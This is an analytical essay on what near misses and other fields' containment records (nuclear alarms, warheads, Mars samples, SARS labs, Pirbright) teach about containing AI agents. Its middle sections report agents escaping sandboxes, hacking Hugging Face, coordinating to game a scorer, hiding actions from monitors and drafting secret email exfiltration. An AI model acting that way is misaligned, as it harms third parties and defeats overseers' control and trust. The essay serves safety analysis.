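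*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines responses to hazards that included hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect how managers respond to it.

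A near miss offers some reassurance because it shows that one layer held, but it is usually stronger evidence that the other layers are weak. Suppose the operators think it equally likely that the training and the monitor fail together once in 10,000 demands or once in 1,000, and equally likely that the isolation fails one time in 100 or one time in 10. Within the first 1,000 demands, the training and the monitor fail together once, and the isolation holds. The probability that the first two layers have the higher failure rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, while the probability that the isolation has its higher failure rate falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. The operators' estimate of the overall risk should therefore rise by more than 40 per cent.

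Before it lost *Challenger*, NASA treated a near miss as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seal was not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

### What nuclear close calls say about war

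In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

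Scholars disagree about how close such events came to war. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the research institute Chatham House reviewed 13 cases and concluded that individual judgement, sometimes against procedure, had repeatedly prevented escalation. Bruno Tertrais examined many of the same cases in *On the Brink: Really?* (2017) and concluded that none had come very close to nuclear war. He thought sound safeguards and cautious leaders explained the outcome better than luck.

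The two sides mostly agree about what failed but disagree about the layers that held. People who think another officer in Petrov's place would have passed the warning on see the incident as a near disaster, while those who think his superiors would have waited for radar confirmation believe the system had several layers to spare. The historical record doesn't show what his superiors would have done, because Petrov gave them no reason to act.

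The number of close calls helps only a little in estimating how likely each was to lead to war. If there were 20, each with the same independent chance of doing so, the absence of a war puts that chance below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That excludes a chance of one in two, but a chance of one in ten would still leave a 12 per cent probability of getting through all 20 without a war.

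In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman tried to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from the historical record, using what amounts to precursor analysis. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started a major nuclear crisis, one of which, in Cuba, did. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 per cent chance that this leads to full-scale war. The resulting yearly risk of full-scale war from this one route is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. That 25-fold range comes entirely from his assumptions about the last two layers, which have never failed.

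It is also doubtful that the human layers fail independently. In a calm month, officers and leaders expect no attack and are sceptical of a false alarm. During a crisis, they may already expect an attack, so several human layers could weaken at once. A long series of false alarms in quiet times is therefore poor evidence of how those layers would perform in a crisis.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

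AI developers had a run of survivable failures in 2026 that show how well learning from small failures works in practice. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no direct access to the internet, and could get software packages only from an internal store. Many agents got out through that store, found passwords that strangers had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July.

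OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside the package store. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

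Nearly every layer failed or was missing. The agents' training failed, although a few agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its products so the test would show the models' full ability. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests. The isolation failed because the package store could reach the internet and contained flaws nobody knew about.

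Luck seems to have limited the attack more than any containment layer did. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack slowed on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of its coordinators, and because what the agents had stolen did not help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had returned to attack the company's internal systems, and its staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

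The precursors began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July so many agents were using the store that it crashed. A precursor analysis in late May would have produced a very high score, because the training and the isolation had already failed together and no monitor was running.

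After the crash, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, removed a shared password and rebuilt the store, which unintentionally erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another route to the internet and set up a new board. The people in charge of the repair had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. The repair also did not address the part of the cause that was in the models. Some of these agents had been in training while the first board and the earlier route to the internet were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded them for working around their restrictions.

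In August OpenAI announced much broader changes. It removed the package store from these research environments, put risky work behind two separate sets of network controls, and extended its monitors to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved those monitors using lessons from this incident, so the result does not show how well they would catch a different one.

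The outside investigation had limits as well. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs. Before their report came out, METR had argued that such investigations should also assess whether a developer's planned repairs would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although Sol was one of the two models involved. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, apparently in small trials of a way to fool the scorer.

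### Breaches at Anthropic and the 122 runs

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes cases where models defeated the isolation from cases where configuration errors left a route open while the instructions described a simulation. Anthropic's breaches were of the second kind. The isolation did not meet its specification, which an engineer could have discovered before the test by trying to reach the internet from inside.

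The models' conduct is harder to judge because attacking a simulated company was their assigned task. But a model that too readily believes its targets are simulated is dangerous when they are real. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so up to three months passed before the public heard about them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

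Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five such cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and also describes the AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately opened the network, so the study tested the agents' training rather than their isolation. Of these cases, only the AISI study has a known number of attempts. Allowing for chance, the failure rate in runs like these was probably between 4 and 15 per cent. Outsiders cannot calculate such a rate when a company reports three breaches without saying how many tests it ran.

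### Whether the repairs held

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI made its August reforms public, a research model got round them by using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

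During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as "building an offline world".

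OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out difficult routes, and agents had found several of those in July. METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not checked the fixes.

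Another failure followed within three weeks of the restart. On 17 October an agent in training was writing a document about health and fitness when the system replaced its long working record with a summary, a routine step. The agent then began writing programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the incident, according to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026). OpenAI suspects that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. If so, a repair may have caused a new failure.

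On this evidence, OpenAI got better at noticing failures and responding to them, but not clearly better at isolation. Its agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days before the alarm on 19 July. In September the company paused its most important work soon after an escape, and in October it caught a harmful plan before anything had happened. But these comparisons leave out any failures that nobody noticed.

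Outsiders also don't see everything that developers notice. In September, OpenAI described six more incidents under a new reporting policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has tested the claims yet. The security firm Manifold has catalogued 59 public incidents involving AI agents from various companies. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time to disclosure was 70 days and that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

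OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run. Inc. Russia reports that another of the groups, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. An air accident investigator would not accept those terms, but the agreement still gives more access than the July investigation had, because it includes the safeguards.

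### When a small failure informs about a large one

A small failure is good evidence about a large one if the same cause would produce both. The July agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and they discussed their plans at length where anyone could read them. An agent trying to do irreversible harm might be far more careful, so the July failure is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave. It is much stronger evidence about the isolation, because a hole in a network is open to any agent, whatever its goal.

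The same layers also have to be in place for failures in one setting to be good evidence about another. OpenAI reported that its usual product instructions and software could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack other systems in the same test. If that is right, the July failure rate greatly overstates the risk from its products. But years of safe product use would be equally weak evidence about research tests without those protections, and developers often run their newest models in such tests first.

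How people detect failures matters most when the agent can hide them. Suppose agents cause 100 near misses a year and hide none of them, and a later model causes 200 and hides 90 per cent. The operators will record 20 and conclude that near misses have fallen by 80 per cent, when they have doubled. They can guard against this with evidence the agent does not control, such as records kept on a separate network or reports from the companies it attacks. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July intrusion itself. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, because OpenAI has found more failures since, but there may be others it could not detect.

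Operators can use similar questions to judge a repair. Blocking the route an agent used is worth doing, but it leaves any similar routes open and doesn't change the agent's habit of looking for them. Taking away the package store removes a whole class of routes. Training an agent to stop when a task is impossible may remove one reason to look for them. OpenAI also plans to do this, and it is probably the most important repair and the hardest to check.

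Training can also hide a problem without fixing it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it writing down a plan to cheat. The model learned to cheat without writing down the plan. A developer who trains agents on July's transcripts until the monitors stop flagging them could get the same result and mistake it for success.

To tell the difference, the operators could divide their known incidents into two groups, use the first to improve the training and the monitor, and then recreate the second to see whether the improvement carries over. They should also recreate the conditions of an incident with the old route closed, and watch whether the agent looks for a new one. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that fixed tests cover only known problems and that models can recognise these tests, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки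 ШІ* (2026) reports. Even if a repair passes on unfamiliar cases, it has been shown to work only against failures mild enough for people to have survived and recorded.

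## What other fields show about containment

People in other fields have contained dangers for decades without being able to test the worst failure. American weapons laboratories vouch for nuclear warheads that they aren't allowed to detonate. Space agencies have planned how to bring back Martian rocks that might conceivably carry life, and regulators ask geologists to predict where radioactive waste will be in a million years. Biologists have kept dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories, and viruses have escaped several times. An AI agent differs from all of these, so its operators need a way to tell which lessons apply to it.

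### Warheads that nobody may explode

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. The directors of its three weapons laboratories must still tell the government every year whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether testing needs to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have used a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The agency in charge of the stockpile endorsed it as the principal way to certify warheads, according to GAO (2006). Congress then asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* judged the method "sound and valuable" but unfinished.

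Engineers divide a warhead's operation into gates, which are points it has to pass for the explosion to continue. For each gate they calculate a margin, M, which is the difference between the value the warhead achieves and the minimum it needs. They divide M by U, their uncertainty about those two values. The National Research Council gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. M is 50 volts, U is 15 volts, and M/U is 3.3.

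A high ratio is reassuring, but it doesn't give the probability of failure. If "give or take" describes absolute limits, the detonator never receives less than 140 volts or needs more than 105, so it cannot fail. If the voltages follow bell curves and the "give or take" figures are one standard deviation, it fails about 4 times in a million firings. If they are two standard deviations, it fails about once in 5 billion billion firings. Engineers can choose between these answers only if they know how often extreme values occur, which is the hardest thing to learn from a few tests.

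The Council also wanted the analysis to cover every way a warhead can fail and the connections between them. A warhead that barely passes one gate may reach the next with less margin than the engineers calculated by considering that gate alone. The agent's layers have the same problem, because the monitor matters most when the training has already failed. In 2008 the laboratories' list of gates was still incomplete, and a manager at one laboratory told the Council that quantifying uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality".

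The laboratories could still use their records of real explosions. As they replace ageing parts, though, small changes add up and each warhead differs more from the tested design. The Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without testing it if it was similar enough to a tested one, and asked them to find ways to measure that similarity. Aircraft regulators rely on the same kind of similarity.

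The agent's operators could calculate a margin for their monitor. Suppose it halts the agent 20 seconds after the first suspicious step, give or take 5, and the fastest harmful route anyone has found takes 120 seconds, give or take 20. The margin M is 100 seconds and the uncertainty U is 25, so the ratio is 4. That is better than the detonator's ratio, but it rests on weaker evidence. Engineers learned what the detonator needs by firing many detonators, while the operators can't sample routes that no agent has invented yet and have no archive of full tests. The calculation is still worth doing because the operators have to write down where the 120 seconds came from.

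### A one-in-a-million limit for Mars rocks

The planned return of samples from Mars had a numerical containment target long before anyone built the containers. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, quotes the European version of this target. The probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across must be no more than one in a million during the first hundred years after the samples leave Mars.

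The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) traces the one-in-a-million figure to a 1973 notice in which US regulators described a risk as "essentially zero". They came to use one in a million for a person's lifetime risk of cancer from chemicals in food. Other regulators copied the number for different purposes. Britain's safety authority uses it for a person's risk of dying in a single year, which allows about eighty times as much risk over a lifetime. The Foundation admitted that it is "almost impossible to find a justification" for the number. These limits all concern harm to one person, whereas a harmful Martian organism could affect everybody.

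The Foundation's target measures only the chance of releasing a particle, which engineers can estimate from the design of the seals and the conditions of the flight. They can't estimate the chance that the particle holds an organism, or that the organism would do harm. So the Foundation set what it called a level of assurance against release and declined to define an acceptable level of risk. AI operators could likewise state how likely an agent is to get out separately from what they think it would do afterwards.

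The size limit depends on biology. It used to be 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest free-living microbes. The Foundation cut it to 0.01 because viruses can be as small as 0.017 micrometres, and because bacteria can exchange genes through virus-like particles only slightly larger. A seal that passed verification under the old limit might still have let such particles through.

NASA (2022) planned to work toward the one-in-a-million target by "breaking the chain" of contact with Mars. An enclosure would keep Martian dust off the sample container, and spacecraft in orbit would seal the container inside further vessels. Engineers have to divide the one-in-a-million probability between at least two routes, leaks from inside the container and dust on its outside. If they gave each route half, two independent seals on one route would each need a failure probability of about 1 in 1,400.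 A hard landing could break both seals at once, so meeting that figure would not be enough.

Sterilisation is a more interesting layer because manufacturers of surgical instruments already support claims of a one-in-a-million chance of contamination without running a million tests. Steady heat kills about 90 per cent of the remaining spores in each period of a fixed length. If nine minutes of heat reduces a million spores to about one, another nine minutes should reduce the expected number to about one millionth. Nobody observes that second reduction. Manufacturers infer it from a known relation between dose and effect, and the inference fails if some spores sit in a clump that heat or chemicals reach slowly. Engineers have to assume that Martian life would break down much as life on Earth does. Nobody knows of any such relation for an AI agent, so doubling the training or the number of monitors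 doesn't reduce failures by a predictable amount.

Taken literally, the hundred-year limit also covers the time the samples spend in a laboratory on Earth. Spread evenly over the century, it allows a release probability of about 1 in 100 million a year. Alvin Smith and his colleagues expected NASA to require containment of any unsterilised material, and *Mars sample return campaign* (2026) proposes a three-step test for deciding when samples are safe to release. Under the zero-failure rule, finding no life in 299 random portions, even with a perfect detector, would support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 such portions contain life.

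The samples are still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund the existing programme, but China plans its own mission for around 2028. The European review that Stoll presented that month kept the limit but called it a "practical convention". The review considered the samples less risky than material from deep underground would be, but did not consider that a reason for weaker precautions.

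### Rocks as evidence about the next million years

A nuclear waste repository has to work for longer than any institution has lasted. The American standard for the proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covers a million years. Engineers model how water will corrode the canisters and carry radioactive elements through the rock, but they can't wait a million years to check the forecast.

Nuclear waste researchers look for natural analogues, places where a similar process has run for a very long time. About two billion years ago, groundwater set off nuclear chain reactions in uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon. The plutonium they produced hardly moved before it decayed, though much of the caesium and the gases escaped. At Cigar Lake in Canada, clay has surrounded a rich uranium deposit for more than a billion years, and there is no trace of the deposit at the surface. To learn how metal canisters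 might corrode, engineers have studied about 875,000 nails that Roman soldiers buried in Scotland around AD 87. The outer nails rusted into a crust that protected the ones inside.

Analogues are good evidence that a particular process can stay slow over periods too long to test in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about a complete repository, which also has shafts, steel and hot waste. They are also subject to survivorship bias. Uranium ore that dissolved and washed away is no longer there to study, so the deposits geologists find probably make rock look better at holding uranium than it is.

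In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of an open natural system. By verification they meant proving that a model is true, which is much stricter than checking a system against its specification. A groundwater model needs inputs that nobody can measure completely, such as how easily water moves through the rock between two boreholes, so modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. If a forecast fails, they can't be sure which assumption was wrong, and if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out. Several models can also fit the same past data but give different forecasts. The paper concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never prove it true, and that models are most useful for challenging what people believe.

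Taken strictly, this argument rules out validating almost anything, since every working machine is open to influences that its designers left out. Engineers usually claim only that a model is good enough for a stated use. The argument is more useful as a warning that the more open a system is, the harder it is to validate. Yucca Mountain illustrates this. In 1996 scientists reported finding traces of chlorine-36 from the bomb tests of the 1950s deep in the mountain, which suggested that some water had travelled about 300 metres down in less than fifty years, far faster than most estimates. A later study failed to reproduce the finding, and the dispute was never properly settled. An agent's trained conduct is more like the mountain than like an isolated computer network, which is far less open because people built it and can list its cables.

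The United States has one working deep repository, in a salt bed in New Mexico. Its best-known failure, which did not involve groundwater, came in February 2014, fifteen years into the ten thousand that its safety analysis covered. Staff at Los Alamos had packed some waste with organic cat litter instead of an inorganic absorbent, which was the safe choice. The mixture heated up and burst a drum underground. An alarm switched the ventilation to filters, but a little contaminated air leaked past them.

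### The quarantine for the Moon

When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA quarantined the astronauts, their spacecraft and their rocks in case they carried lunar microbes. Official statements described very thorough precautions. In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, Degroot (2023) found many breaches and argued that officials had prioritized likely dangers to the astronauts over an unlikely danger to the Earth.

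The first layer was the spacecraft, which was supposed to stay sealed until it was inside a quarantine facility. NASA decided that a sealed capsule might suffocate or drown the crew, so it let the capsule vent during the descent and had the astronauts climb out at sea. They wore isolation suits as a substitute and found salt water inside them. At the laboratory in Houston, gloves tore on sealed cabinets and a leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. The rules also let a seriously ill astronaut leave for a hospital, on the assumption that any illness would be an ordinary one. An astronaut seriously ill with the kind of infection quarantine was meant to contain could therefore have left.

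People had documented most of these weaknesses. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in the laboratory in December 1968, and containment failed in every room during a rehearsal the following March. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out the problem with the hospital rule. But NASA gave the landing date priority over the quarantine.

NASA's advisers had designed the safeguards around the plague bacterium, the deadliest they could find. John Hodge, who led the inspection, proposed testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which survives harsh conditions, spreads through the air and can infect people with fewer than ten cells. He reasoned that containment depends on how easily something gets out, whatever it does afterwards. NASA rejected the proposal because the test might have made its own staff ill. The agent's operators should also choose test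 attackers by how easily they could get out, and they can do so with less danger.

Nobody caught a lunar disease, but in *Cosmic luck*, Scoles quotes Degroot's conclusion that the quarantine seemed to succeed "only because it was not needed". Because the Moon had no life, the layers had nothing to contain, and the absence of failures is not evidence of their reliability.

### Three laboratories and one virus

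SARS, a severe respiratory disease, killed nearly 800 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next ten months the virus infected staff at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and each time it got past a different layer of containment.

The Singapore patient was a doctoral student who was not studying SARS. *Recent Singapore SARS case a laboratory accident* (Senio, 2003) reports that he had been working with West Nile virus about three and a half days before he fell ill. Investigators found genetic traces of SARS in West Nile samples and concluded that standards were not good enough for such dangerous viruses, according to *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection*. The separation between samples had failed, and the student had assumed that a tube held only the virus named on its label.

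*Laboratory-acquired SARS raises worries on biosafety* (Orellana, 2004) reports that the Taipei patient was testing herbal remedies against the virus in a laboratory of the highest containment level. Sealed cabinets could protect him only while they were closed, and investigators suspected that he caught the virus while cleaning up a spill in one that he assumed disinfectant had made safe to open.

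Walgate's *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* reports that two researchers in Beijing caught the SARS virus, apparently in separate incidents. According to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (2004), the outbreak infected nine people and killed one. Staff had been using the virus in an ordinary laboratory because they believed a chemical treatment had inactivated it. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* notes that the World Health Organization wanted the treatment checked further and could not exclude other causes. If the treatment was at fault, the sealed rooms could not have prevented the outbreak, because staff had carried the virus out of them, believing it harmless.

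The first two infections, in Singapore and Taipei, showed every laboratory that SARS could escape, but they gave no specific warning about inactivated virus. A manager in Beijing could have learned a lot from them about labels and spills and still missed the failure in her own building.

### The drain at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on two farms in Surrey, near a site at Pirbright that a publicly funded institute shared with the vaccine company Merial. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) established that both laboratories were using the outbreak strain, which was not believed to be circulating in nature. The institute was working with small quantities, while Merial had just grown 12,000 litres. Inspectors found nothing wrong with the air filters or low-pressure rooms at either laboratory, and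 a drain became the suspected escape route.

Merial's liquid waste passed through three layers. The company treated it with citric acid, a buried pipe carried it across the institute's land, and a treatment plant held it in caustic soda for 24 hours. Government inspectors did not expect the acid to kill everything, so they counted the pipe as part of the highest category of containment.

Citric acid works well in clear liquid, but some of the waste was a sludge of broken cells that could shield the virus. Nobody had validated the treatment on sludge. Merial's site director thought that up to 10 per cent of the virus might stay in the sludge. Spratt worked out that even if the acid then destroyed 99.99 per cent, about a billion infectious units would enter the pipe.

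Parts of the drainage system were about fifty years old, and a camera survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots. These defects would have caused little concern in an ordinary drain, and people seem to have treated this one as ordinary. Heavy rain on 20 July may have brought the virus to the surface, where builders' lorries could have picked it up and carried it along the lane to the first farm's cattle.

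The evidence for this route is circumstantial. Spratt warned that nobody had found live virus in the soil and that the cause might never be established. The pipe had probably leaked for months or years without starting an outbreak. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) also concluded that a leak from the drains was likely. But the Executive found that Merial had met its obligation to treat the waste before discharge, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). A containment plan can therefore fail even when an organisation carries out its own part correctly.

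Both weak layers had already been documented. Letters about replacing the pipe went back to 2003, but the parties could not agree on cost and responsibility. In August 2004 the environment department wrote to Merial that treated waste was still potentially contaminated and had to be contained all the way to the final plant. Merial's director knew that live virus was probably entering the drain, but the safety officer at the institute, which ran the pipe, did not. Two government bodies inspected Merial without exchanging their reports.

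### How to transfer a lesson

Lessons drawn from Pirbright can easily be too narrow to apply to an AI agent ("replace old drains") or so broad that they apply to everything ("be careful"). A more useful way to draw a lesson has four steps, and the last can show that the lesson doesn't apply.

The operators first describe how the failure happened in words that are not specific to the original field. At Pirbright, an early layer removed only part of a danger. The rest travelled through a shared channel that officially counted as containment, but people maintained it as an ordinary utility because those at its two ends disagreed about what it carried.

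They then check whether the same causes exist in their own system. The agent's isolated network has no permanent link to the outside, but staff still have to bring in software and take out results, logs and backups.

| Cause at Pirbright | What to look for around the isolated network |
|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the acid on sludge | A filter for outgoing files that nobody has tried on damaged or compressed ones |
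| Two organisations shared a drain | Drives, laptops or backup systems that also serve other networks |
| Safety officers disagreed about live virus | Staff who disagree about whether the agent can influence what leaves |
| Nobody inspected the pipe as containment | Equipment that belongs to a general IT team and falls outside the safety audit |
| Rain and building work disturbed the site | Repairs, power cuts and updates that change how data travels |

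This mechanism has already occurred in AI. The package store through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 was a shared service that counted as part of the isolation. The resemblance gives the analogy some support, but people noticed it only after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

The third step is to list the differences that matter and say whether each makes containment harder or easier. Foot-and-mouth virus dies in soil within days or weeks and reaches an animal only by chance, but a copied program doesn't decay and an agent may look for a way out. Pirbright therefore understates the danger of a similar gap in a network. However, such a gap should be easier to find, because operators can record everything that crosses a network's boundary, whereas nobody could have recorded what seeped out of a clay pipe.

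Finally, the operators write down a test that could disprove their claim that they have a Pirbright problem. Plumbers trace leaks by putting dye in a drain. The operators could similarly plant 299 harmless markers in the agent's output, including logs, crash reports and damaged files as well as ordinary text, and do some of this while repairs are under way. They would list in advance where each marker is allowed to go, then search everywhere else. They would also separately ask the people at each end of every channel what it carries. If no marker strays and the answers agree, the operators should drop the claim. They could then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 markers of these kinds would stray, provided the trials were independent and the search was complete. This result would not show that the isolation would hold against an agent that was trying to leave.

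The test would almost certainly have worked on the original failure at Pirbright. The first full survey of the pipe found the defects, and a short conversation between the two safety officers would have exposed their disagreement.

### A danger that can think

A reader commenting on a Foom article about Dung and Mai's study of AI safety techniques argued that lessons for AI should come only from fields with an intelligent opponent. Such an opponent can make layers fail together even if their failures would normally be unrelated.

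Suppose each of three containment layers has a gap on one day in a hundred, at random. All three gaps are open on the same day about once in 2,700 years, so a virus that needs them all open at once will rarely get out. An agent that can get through one gap, stay hidden and wait for the next needs only about 300 days on average. Viruses, waste and warheads never do this, so a long record of containing them is weak evidence of how well we can contain something that does.

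The containment failures described here began with maintenance, procedure or organisation. A deadline overrode the lunar quarantine, someone chose the wrong cat litter, and a pipe wasn't replaced because nobody paid for it. The usual argument for applying such cases to AI is that most recorded containment failures began this way, and AI containment also depends on maintenance, procedure and organisation. But we can't infer what share of AI failures would begin this way, because records from fields without an intelligent opponent contain no failures caused by one.

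The reply is stronger when people use it only to draw lessons from failures in other fields. If a virus with no intentions can get through a neglected channel, an agent looking for a way out probably can too. In 2015, for example, two murderers escaped from a maximum-security prison in New York State after months of cutting through walls and pipes. Their resourcefulness made the guards' neglect more dangerous, but they also needed the guards to skip inspections and do careless night counts, and an employee to smuggle in tools.

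Operators can use failures in other fields as a list of things to check, but should be much more cautious about relying on successes. A laboratory that has held a virus for thirty years has shown that its routines work against accidents. Mock attacks on power plants and airports are better evidence of how containment holds up against opponents, although those attackers were human and followed rules.

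### Choosing the analogy after the conclusion

People can usually find a historical case to support what they already want to prove. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of critical tries with two lost spacecraft and a line of forts, while supporters of nuclear power prefer to talk about airliners. Suppose history offers ten plausible comparisons on each side. Three drawn at random would all support a given side only about 11 per cent of the time, but someone choosing deliberately can always find three that do. A list of three supporting cases therefore provides almost no evidence unless we know how the author chose them.

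Apollo, SARS and Pirbright are famous because containment failed, so, like Yudkowsky's cases, they can't show how often containment fails. Spratt described the record of British high-containment laboratories as excellent, though not perfect. He attributed much of that record to investigations of past accidents, which makes it a poor model for dangers where no accident is acceptable.

The operators can reduce this bias by defining the set of cases before they look at the outcomes, for example every reported release from a British high-containment laboratory over twenty years. They can also ask someone who disagrees with them to choose half of the comparisons. They should publish the transfers that failed their tests, too. If they looked for problems like those at Pirbright, Beijing and Singapore and found only one, they should report all three searches.

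## How to report a layer that has not been validated

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. In the preceding years, BAE Systems, its manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and this one should have exposed the danger.

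In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave explained why the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards on its list open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but let its customer believe that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risks instead of assuming safety.

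The Nimrod's engineers had thirty years of flights to study. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for events with hardly any precedent, such as a huge oil spill at sea, the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident, and recovery from a nuclear war. He called these plans "fantasy documents". Planners typically made the event look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one, as when they likened fleeing a nuclear attack to fleeing a hurricane. They often believed what they wrote, but the plans did more to reassure the public than to prepare anyone. The AI agent's operators would be writing a fantasy document if they cited years of keeping ordinary computer viruses off isolated networks as proof that their network will contain a capable agent.

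In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that scientists cannot answer some questions that can be stated in scientific terms. Detecting whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate of mice by half a per cent would require about 8 billion mice. To measure how often reactors have catastrophic accidents, engineers might have to build a thousand reactors and run them for ten thousand years. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ended, because they had no special right to decide questions beyond that point.

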